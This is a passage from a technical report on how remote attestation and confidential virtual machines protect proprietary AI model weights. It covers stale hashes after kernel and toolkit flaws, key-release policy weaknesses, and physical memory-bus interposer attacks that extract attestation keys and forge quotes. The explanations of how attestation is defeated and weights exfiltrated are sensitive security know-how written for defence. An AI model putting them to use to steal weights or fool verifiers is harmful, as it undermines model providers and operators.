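A hash that a verifier trusts can later turn out to belong to vulnerable software, as happened with the toolkit. On 27 September 2024, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) strongly recommended version 1.16.2. NVIDIA's security team then found that the fix in that version was incomplete, so any verifier with 1.16.2 on its list had been accepting vulnerable software from the start. In 2025, Wiz told users to move to 1.17.4, which also fixed the remaining vulnerability, CVE-2025-23359.

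The same thing happened with later versions. On nodes in CDI mode, 1.17.4 contained the flaw that NVIDIA announced in July 2025. Version 1.17.8 fixed that flaw but is affected by the 2026 one. For 351 days, from 15 July 2025 to 1 July 2026, an operator had no public reason to reject the hash of 1.17.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

Vendors may know about a flaw well before the verifier's list changes. By Wiz's dates, NVIDIA published its bulletin on the first flaw on 26 September 2024, 25 days after the flaw was reported, and its bulletin on the second flaw 59 days after that flaw was reported. During those periods, a node could pass attestation while running software that NVIDIA knew was exploitable.

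Boot registers usually don't cover the toolkit, because it runs only after the kernel has started. An operator who wants the verifier to check the toolkit's version has to measure either files after boot or the complete system image. Boot registers do cover the kernel, and its hash goes out of date in the same way.

Researchers disclosed several kernel flaws in 2026 that let a container take over its host. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes one that lets an attacker change the cached copy of any readable file, four bytes at a time. Im's team used it to get from a container to root on the host. For Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers*, an engineer tried it on a kernel from the company's container platform and got root inside the container within seconds. An approved kernel with this flaw has the same hash before and after the attack. The attack changes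 the file in memory, so the copy on disk can also keep its hash.

Another kernel flaw, CVE-2026-23111, came from a single misplaced exclamation mark. According to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*, developers fixed it on 5 February 2026, and the security firm Exodus Intelligence published a full technical account on 8 June. An operator who still had the old kernel's hash on the list by then would have been accepting a kernel that attackers had detailed instructions for exploiting.

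AI tools may further shorten the useful life of a hash. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that an AI system from the security company XBOW found a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-72018, in code that human reviewers had largely overlooked. The system did most of the work, from choosing where to look to developing the attack. Exploiting the flaw requires network administration rights, which many privileged containers have. The kernel's developers fixed it in July.

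Cybernews also cites a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by around late September, or roughly 22 a day. Both the count and the XBOW report come from companies that sell AI security tools. The kernel's developers assign CVE numbers generously, so most of those vulnerabilities probably don't help anyone escape a container. But if one in a thousand did, an operator would have had to retire a kernel hash about six times in nine months.

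An operator can retire a hash quickly only if a repaired version exists. Depthfirst, the source of the count, says that major Linux distributions are far behind in adding kernel fixes to the versions they support. Until the fix arrives, the operator can keep accepting a kernel with a known flaw, switch off the affected feature if the node can do without it, or take the node out of service.

Attestation records show which nodes booted the flawed kernel and when. Once the flaw is known on Thursday, an operator who has kept the event logs can search Monday's log for that kernel and find every node that needs an update. Without measurements, the operator would have to trust an inventory that may be wrong or that an intruder may have edited.

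### What a restart repairs

Suppose the operator learns of the escape and forces the example node to restart at 16:00 on Thursday. The restart clears any implant held only in memory, and the node produces a third quote. If that quote is clean and the measurements are accurate, the attacker has not altered the measured boot chain. Without attestation, the operator couldn't rule out that the attacker had replaced the bootloader or firmware in those two hours, and might have to rebuild the server.

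The verifier can also confirm that the restart happened, because every quote includes a counter that increases each time the TPM resets. An intruder with root could imitate a restart by having Linux load a new kernel without going through the firmware, but this would not increase the counter.

A restart undoes changes like those Copy Fail makes to cached files, because the node reads the original files from disk again, but it does not remove the flaw in the toolkit. If the node restarts with the same toolkit and runs the same tampered image, the container can escape again within minutes. The operator has to remove the image and install the fixed toolkit before releasing another key.

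The attacker may also have left something on the disk outside the measured chain, such as a scheduled job or a new login account. These survive the restart, and the boot quote stays clean. The operator has to replace the disk's contents with a fresh copy of the approved system to remove them. GPU firmware is a further risk. The SoCal Linux Expo slides warn of an attacker who controls the GPU card and survives restarts and a wiped operating system. The operator would need separate evidence about the card's firmware to rule this out.

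Restarting the node doesn't retrieve the 600 GB that left it at 14:20 or invalidate the passwords and access tokens that the attacker copied. The operator has to replace those passwords and tokens on every system that accepts them.

Restarting every node on a schedule limits how long an intruder can stay, but a daily restart would rarely interrupt a copy that takes 20 minutes. If the operator also caps outgoing traffic at 20 GB a day, the same copy takes 30 days. An intruder whose code is only in memory would then have to break in again after each restart, about 30 times, and might be caught on any attempt.

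## A confidential virtual machine that holds a proprietary model

An attacker who escapes from a container and gains root on the host can read everything in the node's main memory. A confidential virtual machine blocks much of that access. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system, called the guest, on part of a physical server. Normally, the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machine) and anyone with root on the host can read all of the virtual machine's memory. A confidential virtual machine runs inside a TEE, where the processor blocks those reads.

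NVIDIA applies this to AI models in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference design last updated in June 2026. The design is for a customer that wants to run a provider's model on its own servers to keep its data there. The provider will let the customer use the model but doesn't want to hand over the weights. The customer's administrators have root on the host, so the provider has to assume that the node's legitimate owner might try to steal the weights.

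### A boundary in the processor

The design uses AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, processor features that give each virtual machine its own memory key. The processor's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. Host software never gets the key. Encryption covers all of the virtual machine's memory by default, according to the slides of *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, which cover NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs. Someone who reads that memory from the host gets ciphertext or nothing.

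The encryption is transparent to programs inside the guest. The guest's page cache can still hold a readable copy of the weights, as the ordinary node's did, and root inside the guest can read it.

A TPM on the motherboard doesn't measure what starts inside the virtual machine, so the processor supplies that evidence. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test by the security company CENSUS of a system on Google Cloud, explains how this works with TDX. One register records the guest's initial firmware. Four others work like a TPM's PCRs, and the guest extends them as it boots. The processor puts these values in a report, and a small Intel-signed program outside the guest turns the report into a quote that outsiders can check.

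Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* that the hardware's attestation report covers only the virtual machine's initial memory, which typically contains just the virtual firmware. An attacker could therefore change the kernel or the file system without changing the measurement. One remedy is measured direct boot, in which the hypervisor places the hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its settings in the virtual firmware before the launch. The firmware checks each file against its hash as the file loads, and the report covers the hashes because it covers the firmware. Applications on disk need a further step, because according to NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, the virtual machine can't ensure their integrity or confidentiality unless the designer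 adds them to the attested set.

### From the guest image to readable weights

The provider builds the guest image and disables SSH and interactive login. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the inference server, the attestation client, the GPU libraries and a few start-up and health-check programs. A change to the bootloader, kernel, drivers, inference server or relevant settings changes the measurements, and the key service withholds the production key until someone approves the new values.

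A start then goes as follows:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and gives the key and a release policy to a key service.
2. The customer's platform operator switches on the confidential modes of the processor and GPU and launches the provider's image.
3. The attestation client answers the verifier's random number with evidence from the processor, the GPU and the guest.
4. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong mode.
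5. The key service checks the verdict and the requester's identity, then sends the key into the virtual machine.
6. The inference server reads the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The host carries all of the guest's network traffic, so the model key has to cross a machine that the provider doesn't trust. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a way to deliver the key. The guest includes a temporary public key in its signed attestation document. The key service checks the document and encrypts the model key with that public key. Only the guest has the private half, so the host can delay or drop the message but can't read it.

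### The path to the GPU

The weights still have to reach the GPU, a separate device. The processor's memory encryption prevents the GPU from reading the guest's memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two solutions. In the older one, the guest encrypts the data again and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The newer solution extends the TEE to the GPU and encrypts the link in hardware, so it needs no bounce buffer. It works only if the processor and the GPU both support it and any switch between them lets the encrypted traffic through.

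After that, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. The slides on Hopper show hardware firewalls around a protected region, and ACM Queue also describes GPU memory as divided into protected and unprotected parts. The firewalls restrict who can read the protected region, but they don't encrypt its contents.

| Where the weights are | Their form there | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| Disk or download | Encrypted file | The model key |
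| Guest's main memory, including its page cache | Encrypted by the processor | The virtual machine's memory key and access control |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted by the guest | A key shared by the guest's driver and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Readable | Access control only |
| Processor caches and GPU cores | Readable | Access control only |

A flaw in the GPU's firewalls therefore exposes unencrypted weights to the host, whereas a host that gets past the checks on main memory may still find only ciphertext.

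The example node's 600 GB model poses a further difficulty because it needs several GPUs in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server with eight GPUs but assigns one GPU to each virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists about 96 GB of memory for each of those GPUs, less than a sixth of what the example model needs. NVIDIA offers a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for eight-GPU Hopper servers. In this mode, the GPUs exchange data over links whose security Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover. In CENSUS's test, the driver and firmware did not yet support the encrypted channels for transfers between GPUs.

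### What root on the host gets now

Suppose the attacker from the container escape gains root on such a host on Thursday at 14:00. The host's disk holds the encrypted model file, as does its page cache if the host has read that file. A dump of the guest's memory contains no readable weights. The attacker can't debug the inference server through the host's kernel, because the server runs on the guest's kernel. The host also has no NVIDIA driver to tamper with, because the driver runs only inside the guest.

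Operators can test some of this before they load a real model. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* has them try SSH, the console, a debugger and a memory dump from the hypervisor. Each attempt has to fail or go through an emergency procedure that exposes neither the model nor its key. They also launch the guest with the wrong firmware, disk image or number of virtual processors and check that the key service refuses to give it the key.

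On the ordinary node, the quote was evidence that particular software had started. For the confidential virtual machine, the combined evidence also indicates that the software started behind a particular hardware boundary. That boundary keeps working after boot, whereas a boot measurement covers only startup.

In the earlier calculation, 400 of the 9,900 nodes with clean quotes had an intruder in memory. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the intruder is in the host on 300 of those nodes and in the software that handles the weights on the other 100. If the boundary holds, the intruders in the host can't read the weights, so the share of passing nodes with exposed weights falls from 4.04 per cent to 100/9,900, or about 1.01 per cent. All 400 nodes still produce clean evidence. The isolation causes the improvement, and the provider can use the attestation to check that the isolation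 is switched on before releasing the key.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, writes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but that it adds significant defence in depth and can make attacks from the host harder.

NVIDIA's own claims differ in strength. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says attestation verifies that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software, so that "no unauthorized process can read data". NVIDIA's *Conclusion* calls the model secure and says it is protected from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is the most careful, and excludes vulnerable inference code, payload logging by the application, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels and physical attack. An intruder who exploits vulnerable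 inference code can run an unauthorised process that reads data, so the claim in the *Introduction* holds only with those exclusions.

### A flaw in the attested software

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into two kinds. Systemic risks are inherent in the components that every such system relies on, such as the processor, the GPU and the encryption algorithms. Introduced risks come from how a particular system was designed, built or configured. An operator can find introduced flaws by reviewing and attacking its own system, but it can do little about a systemic flaw except watch for news of it and install the patch.

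A bug in the inference server introduces a risk. The server parses requests from the customer's users, and a parsing error could let a crafted request run code inside the guest, where the weights are also held. The processor would decrypt memory for that code as it does for the inference server, and the boot measurements would stay the same.

The host can also attack over the network. The guest contacts a key service, looks up addresses and opens encrypted connections, and the host can pretend to be the server it is trying to reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in the guest software that does each of these tasks as possible ways in, along with flaws in the guest's kernel and in libraries such as PyTorch. They advise designers to start from an empty base image and add only the libraries the guest needs.

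Once inside, the attacker has to get the weights out. NVIDIA's validated profile allows outgoing connections only to a few services. This helps against an outsider but not against the customer's own administrators, because they run the network and the host that carries the guest's traffic. An administrator who exploits the inference server can collect whatever the guest sends. At the network card's full speed, sending the example model's weights takes 12 seconds.

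The boundary also makes such a break-in harder to notice. A security tool on the host can't search the guest's memory for an intruder, and a small guest image has little room for monitoring software of its own.

### Maintenance, logs and answers

Administrators sometimes need emergency, or "break-glass", access to repair a service that won't start. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the platform operator may relaunch or replace the virtual machine but may not obtain readable keys or a login that bypasses the provider's controls. If the repair changes a measured component, key release stops until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement.

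That last step also shows how a maintenance path can pass attestation. An engineer investigating a fault might build an image with remote login. If the provider approves its measurement for production keys, the verifier will accept the image from then on, and anyone who obtains the login can read the weights.

Debug modes carry the same danger. A TEE may have a mode that lets developers watch the program from outside, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted in that mode, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE. A TDX quote is genuine whether debugging is on or off. It has a field that shows whether the guest is debuggable, but according to CENSUS, the party relying on the quote has to compare that field with its own policy.

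Logs routinely take data out of the guest. NVIDIA's design allows the guest to export figures on load, speed and errors, and NVIDIA recommends that payload logging be off by default. The provider decides which events the software emits and has to keep secrets out of debug traces, while the platform operator decides whether to collect those events. A badly written error handler that writes part of the model's memory to a log would send weights to the operator without any attack. Attestation would still pass if the handler was in the approved image, because its hash would be on the list.

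An attacker who controls the inference server can hide weights in the model's replies to users, even if a firewall blocks every other connection. If each reply can hide 4 KB and the attacker makes 100 requests a second, copying 600 GB takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. Limiting the size and number of replies would slow the copying, unless the attacker also controls the limit.

### The policy that releases the key

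A thief may be able to steal the weights without touching the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a provider that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in one cloud account. Someone who takes over the account's administrator login finds the encrypted file, looks up which key belongs to it, and edits the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt it. Meanwhile, the attested virtual machine keeps running and its attestation quotes remain accurate.

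Moving the key service to a machine that the provider owns removes this route through the cloud account. But the provider then has to build a secure key service and check attestation documents correctly, which are both hard. If the service checks a signature wrongly, an attacker can replace the guest image with a malicious one and still receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging each decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs the weights.

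Old guest images are another weak point. When the provider finds a flaw in an image, it replaces the image but may forget to remove the old measurement from the release policy. An attacker who controls the host can then launch the old version, let it attest, wait for the key and exploit the known flaw. This works even with a genuine hash and the hardware boundary in place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

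Good operating practice can leave this weakness in place. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, written for a related container-based design, tells operators to preserve the previous values when they update the guest so that they can roll back. Operators can do this safely if they archive the old values and remove them from the accepted list. If the old values stay on the list, a guest with the old flaw can still pass attestation.

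NVIDIA also has operators test that a guest fails to decrypt the model at start-up once the provider has disabled the model key. As on an ordinary server, disabling the key doesn't remove the weights from a guest that is already running, and the provider depends on the platform operator to shut that guest down.

### Side channels

A side channel leaks a secret through a computation's side effects, such as its timing or its use of a shared cache. The attacker never reads the protected memory, so neither access control nor attestation detects the attack. GPUs in confidential mode disable their performance counters, which removes one source of side-channel information.

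*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPU feature, found a smaller leak in the messages between the driver and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of each message but not the data that organise the message queue. An attacker on the host can find the queue by searching shared memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. The paper still calls the feature a major step forward, and concludes that it secures bulk data but not always the surrounding context.

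That leak does not reveal any weights, and a side channel would usually be a slow way to copy 600 GB. As on the ordinary server, the model key is a more practical target because it is small, and here the host already controls the disk that holds the encrypted file.

### What CENSUS found on a working system

CENSUS tested Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in April 2025, on early-access machines at Google Cloud. Intel's service for attesting both parts together didn't work there, so the testers joined the two checks themselves. Their server in the guest created a certificate and put the certificate's hash in the processor's quote. The client checked the quote, then asked for the GPU's evidence over a connection secured with that certificate. This showed the client that the GPU evidence came through the guest it had just checked.

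The joint check is necessary because the GPU's evidence covers its firmware and the settings fused into the chip, but not the driver. The driver runs in the guest's kernel and sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with that session while the GPU reports nothing wrong. The guest's measurements therefore have to include the driver, as they do in NVIDIA's design. Intel says more generally that trust in the GPU depends on the processor's TEE, so attesting both is stronger than attesting the GPU alone.

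CENSUS also tried to find out what software the hashes represented. The testers rebuilt Intel's quoting program from source and got the same hash as the official version. They could also predict some of the guest's boot measurements from a public Ubuntu image. But they couldn't rebuild the TDX module, the Intel software that enforces the isolation, so they had to accept its hash on trust. Google offered a tool to verify the guest's firmware but didn't provide its source code.

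According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could sign a false quote that outsiders would accept. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but during the test it found and reported an ordinary bug in Intel's attestation service. A client that accepts the service's result without comparing it with the original quote relies on the service as well as the hardware.

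The core attestation and isolation worked as intended in the test, but a newer driver than the recommended one crashed the guest's kernel. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* also lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatched measurement. The workaround begins with fully stopping the virtual machine. An operator who often sees such false alarms may be tempted to loosen the policy, which would introduce a risk.

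### Closing the machine after it starts

Measuring a confidential virtual machine at boot doesn't prevent later logins. Its owner can normally log in and install software without changing the attestation report. Chen and colleagues address this problem in Citadel++, a system that lets several data owners train a model together without showing one another their data or the model. The company that runs the service owns the virtual machines.

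Citadel++ adds a policy that removes the management interfaces. It disables SSH and the command that lets an administrator run programs inside a container, and leaves only a few network functions that training needs. The policy's hash goes into a field of the attestation report at launch. A program in the guest installs the policy only if it matches that hash, and the guest's measurements cover this program. A data owner who checks the report learns which rules the machine will apply from then on.

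The same policy lists the expected hashes of the container images. A Linux feature called dm-verity checks each block of an image as the guest reads it, so the guest gets an error if the host swaps a file after launch. This enforces the approved state during the run, at least for files on disk.

Citadel++ also restricts the code that handles the data, because a malicious model owner could have written it. The code runs as an unprivileged process that can communicate only with the service program that started it, and it gets a new file system at each training step. For one transformer model, the protections added 3.6 per cent overhead to training compared with a version without the sandbox.

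An inference provider could use this arrangement. If the program that parses requests ran in such a sandbox, apart from the weights, an attacker who exploited a parsing bug would gain less access. The process that computes with the weights would still need access to them. The kernel enforces these restrictions, so a kernel flaw could undo them while the report still shows the approved policy. Chen and colleagues also assume that the TEE works and leave side channels and physical attacks out of scope.

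### How far inspection answers the doubts

The software engineer Eric Chiang objects that trust in a confidential system depends on its software and operating model as much as on its hardware. The cases above of the vulnerable parser, the approved debug image and the edited policy support him, because the hardware works as its makers promised in all three.

The usual reply is that people can inspect software that is measured and published. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code for the program that handles the weights. Auditing the source doesn't show what is in the compiled program, so they also recommend reproducible builds. One party publishes the compiled program, the others build it from the same source, and they all compare hashes. If the hashes match, the hash in the quote identifies a program built from code that an auditor has read. The Citadel++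 service code is open for the same reason.

Under NVIDIA's less demanding design, the parties agree on signed files, measurements, network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code. But NVIDIA says that high-assurance deployments may still need source review or reproducible builds.

The reply works better for protecting weights than it first appears, because the provider builds the guest image and can read its own code without publishing it. Publication mainly helps customers, who want to know what the image does with their data. The provider has difficulty checking the components it didn't write. CENSUS couldn't reproduce the TDX module, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the GPU side was hard to analyse because NVIDIA's technology is proprietary and public specifications are lacking.

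An audit may also miss a bug, in which case a matching hash confirms only that the guest runs the buggy code. The code doesn't show who can approve a new measurement, sign an image or change the release policy. A provider can limit those powers by requiring two people to approve each change and keeping a record that neither can alter, but the guest's quote contains no evidence of these controls.

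## Physical attacks on the memory of attested machines

Memory encryption in a confidential virtual machine prevents an administrator who logs in to the host from reading the virtual machine's memory. An administrator who can open the server's case can also try to tamper with the removable memory modules or intercept data as it crosses the motherboard between them and the processor. NVIDIA's reference design and Citadel++ exclude physical attacks from their threat models. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that these attacks had become cheap.

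In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues showed that someone with physical access could follow which memory addresses a protected program used, because the addresses were sent unencrypted. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated. They carried out such an attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

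### What the researchers recovered

The TEE.fail attack became public in October 2025, shortly after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read the memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters the traffic so that two addresses refer to the same memory location.

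KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Both attacks targeted SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects part of a program (an enclave) instead of a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail also broke TDX and SEV-SNP, which NVIDIA's design for model weights relies on.

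| Attack | Processors | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | Direct access to the hardware | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Read and write access to SGX memory, including attestation keys |
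| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon, 5th generation; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified kernel | Intel's certification key for the machine; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

DDR5 is the newer memory type, so an operator can't avoid the problem by buying current servers. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

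A TEE.fail attacker has to modify the host's kernel. The guest's measurements don't cover that kernel, so the guest's quote stays clean. A separate boot attestation of the host could reveal an altered kernel file, but not a change the attacker makes in memory after the host starts.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically. With the same key, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. A toy cipher that adds the key, the address and the data, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, shows the problem. With key 7, address 2 and data 4:

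```
without a write counter:  7 + 2 + 4          -> 13, 13, 13
with a write counter:     7 + 2 + 4 + count  -> 14, 15, 0
```

In the first line, anyone who sees 13 twice at this address knows, even without the key, that the data were the same both times. If they can also work out what the data were once, they will recognise the value whenever it returns. Intel describes the result as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext, and says it works for low-entropy data, which has few likely values.

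The second line resembles the SGX version that Intel built for personal computers, where the encryption changed with every write. That version could protect only 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues write that the change to deterministic encryption was meant to raise the limit to 1 TB. The example model needs 600 GB, so the older and stronger design could not have held it.

### A truthful quote from a tapped machine

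Suppose the operator fits an interposer to the example node and launches the model provider's approved guest. The processor is genuine, the guest image is the right one and memory encryption is on. The quote reports this correctly, and the key service releases the model key. The assumption of full coverage fails because the interposer can reach the guest's data, but no measurement includes the interposer.

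Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of theft on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides a guest's ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads the ciphertext from the motherboard. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine.

The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential. Every validating machine holds the same master key. The researchers extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without tampering with the attestation system. A model provider that encrypts every node's copy of the weights with one key runs the same risk, since an attacker who obtained that key by tapping a single node could decrypt every copy.

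None of these experiments copied a large model, and a dictionary would be a poor tool for doing so. The cipher works on 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights. Even if each weight had only 100 likely values, a block would have 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, possible contents. The TEE.fail equipment also monitored only one memory channel, on servers that need at least 16. However, a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. Battering RAM needs no dictionary because it gives the attacker direct read access to the protected memory.

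As with side channels, the model key is an easier target than the weights because it is small. GPU memory is harder to tap than memory on removable modules because it sits inside the GPU package.

### False evidence signed with a stolen key

Stealing an attestation key does more damage, because the attacker no longer needs the approved guest. Each Intel server has a provisioning certification key, certified by Intel, which is used to certify the keys that sign the machine's quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's system listed as fully up to date. With it they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any processor, including one with no protection switched on.

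A forger can therefore write a quote for a confidential virtual machine that doesn't exist. If the quote contains the forger's public key instead of the guest's, a key service built on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design will encrypt the model key for the forger. The forger can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary server.

Most of the checks from the first section don't detect this kind of attack. The table also includes comparing the processor's identifier with a list of approved machines, a check that key services often leave out.

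| What the key service checks | Key stolen from the forger's own machine | Key stolen from an approved machine |
|---|---|---|
| The signature leads back to Intel | Passes | Passes |
| The random number is fresh | Passes | Passes |
| The measurements match the reference values | Passes | Passes |
| The platform is up to date | Passes | Passes |
| The processor is on the approved list | Fails | Passes |

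The last two rows change once someone discovers the theft and revokes the machine's certificate. Until then, the evidence does not show that the key has left the machine.

Once an attacker can forge quotes, the assumption of genuine evidence fails, and the other three no longer matter because they concern a machine that the quote does not describe. The calculation in the first section assumed that a node with a boot compromise never produces a clean quote, but a forger's machine always produces one. It is then as likely to produce a clean quote as a protected machine is, so the quote can't help the key service tell them apart. *πCreds (2026)*, a paper on credentials that depend on TEEs, says that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

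A second report from the GPU doesn't fix this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual combination, in which the remote party checks both a TDX quote and NVIDIA's attestation report for the GPU. The two reports are signed with different companies' keys, but they aren't independent, because the GPU's report doesn't establish which guest is using the GPU. In CENSUS's test, the client could tell which guest was using it only because the GPU's evidence arrived over a connection authenticated by the processor's quote.

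An attacker with a false processor quote can pair it with a genuine GPU report from another computer. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They passed the check for two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, and ran the workloads without any TEE protection. They didn't have to break NVIDIA's hardware or steal a key from a GPU.

A forged processor quote lets the attacker borrow a GPU report, so the two checks do not fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one processor quote in 1,000 is forged and that a GPU report alone would be misleading just as often. Both would then mislead the verifier in close to one case in 1,000, rather than the one in a million expected if the failures were independent.

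### How the chipmakers responded

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the findings. Intel had already said, in response to WireTap and Battering RAM, that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed memory. It therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier operators use to track a vulnerability. Intel kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

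Intel points to a 2021 paper in which it had already stated the exclusion, and AMD points to its original technical paper on SEV-SNP, so buyers who read those documents had fair warning. The exclusion is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's design for self-hosted models. NVIDIA lists unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory among the things that the platform operator is not trusted with, even though the operator has the server in its own building.

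The memory encryption is unlikely to change soon. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

Intel's 5th-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores have a mode that checks the integrity of memory, which Intel says can help against attacks like Battering RAM. The check detects changes to the data, so it does little against a device that only reads memory traffic.

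### Proving who owns the machine

Most of the work since the attacks has tried to establish who controls the machine, which ordinary attestation does not show. Every processor with one of the major TEEs has a unique identifier. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

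Intel has a similar plan called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) defines a draft format for a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. A cloud provider could sign one for each of its servers. Benny_Intel, an Intel forum moderator, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

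The draft warns that statements can become stale. It has no revocation channel of its own, so the only built-in limit is the expiry date, which Intel's tool sets to five years by default. If a cloud provider sells a server after two years, the statement could remain valid for another three, even if the buyer keeps the server in a garage. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. Sakurai's scheme lets the organisation publish a list of certificates it has withdrawn, which helps only if verifiers check the list.

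AMD already offers cloud providers something comparable. Its firmware can sign reports with a key that AMD derives for a particular provider, so the report shows which provider the machine belongs to. According to Sakurai, this option doesn't appear to be available to other organisations, based on AMD's documentation.

Another approach ties the TEE to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's own weaknesses and takes up to 550 milliseconds per quote. The weaknesses are a better reason for caution than the delay, which hardly matters for model weights because the node requests a key only when it loads the model.

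These schemes identify the owner or the machine but don't involve inspecting the building. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organisations, comes closer by recording where individual processors are. Registering a machine can involve a visit, and a majority of the alliance's members must approve the entry.

### Guarded data centres and customers' own premises

The chipmakers' exclusion of these attacks is reasonable if attackers can't reach the server. In a guarded data centre, a thief has to get into the building, open the right machine and also control its kernel. The thief would normally have to turn the server off to remove a memory module, and the operator can notice the interruption. A cloud provider can also give physical access and administrator rights to different employees. Chuang and colleagues advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, although many buy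 the technology to avoid having to.

Guards at the developer's data centre protect only the servers inside it. A forger can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and send a forged quote to the developer's key service over the internet. Data centre security can't stop this if the service accepts quotes from any genuine Intel machine. The developer has to release keys only to processors it knows, and guard those processors. Both steps are practical for a company with its own fleet or a long-term contract with one cloud provider.

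Stealing an attestation key doesn't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the root seed of the key that signs their attestation reports. Physical security at the data centre wouldn't stop an attacker who reached such a machine over the network.

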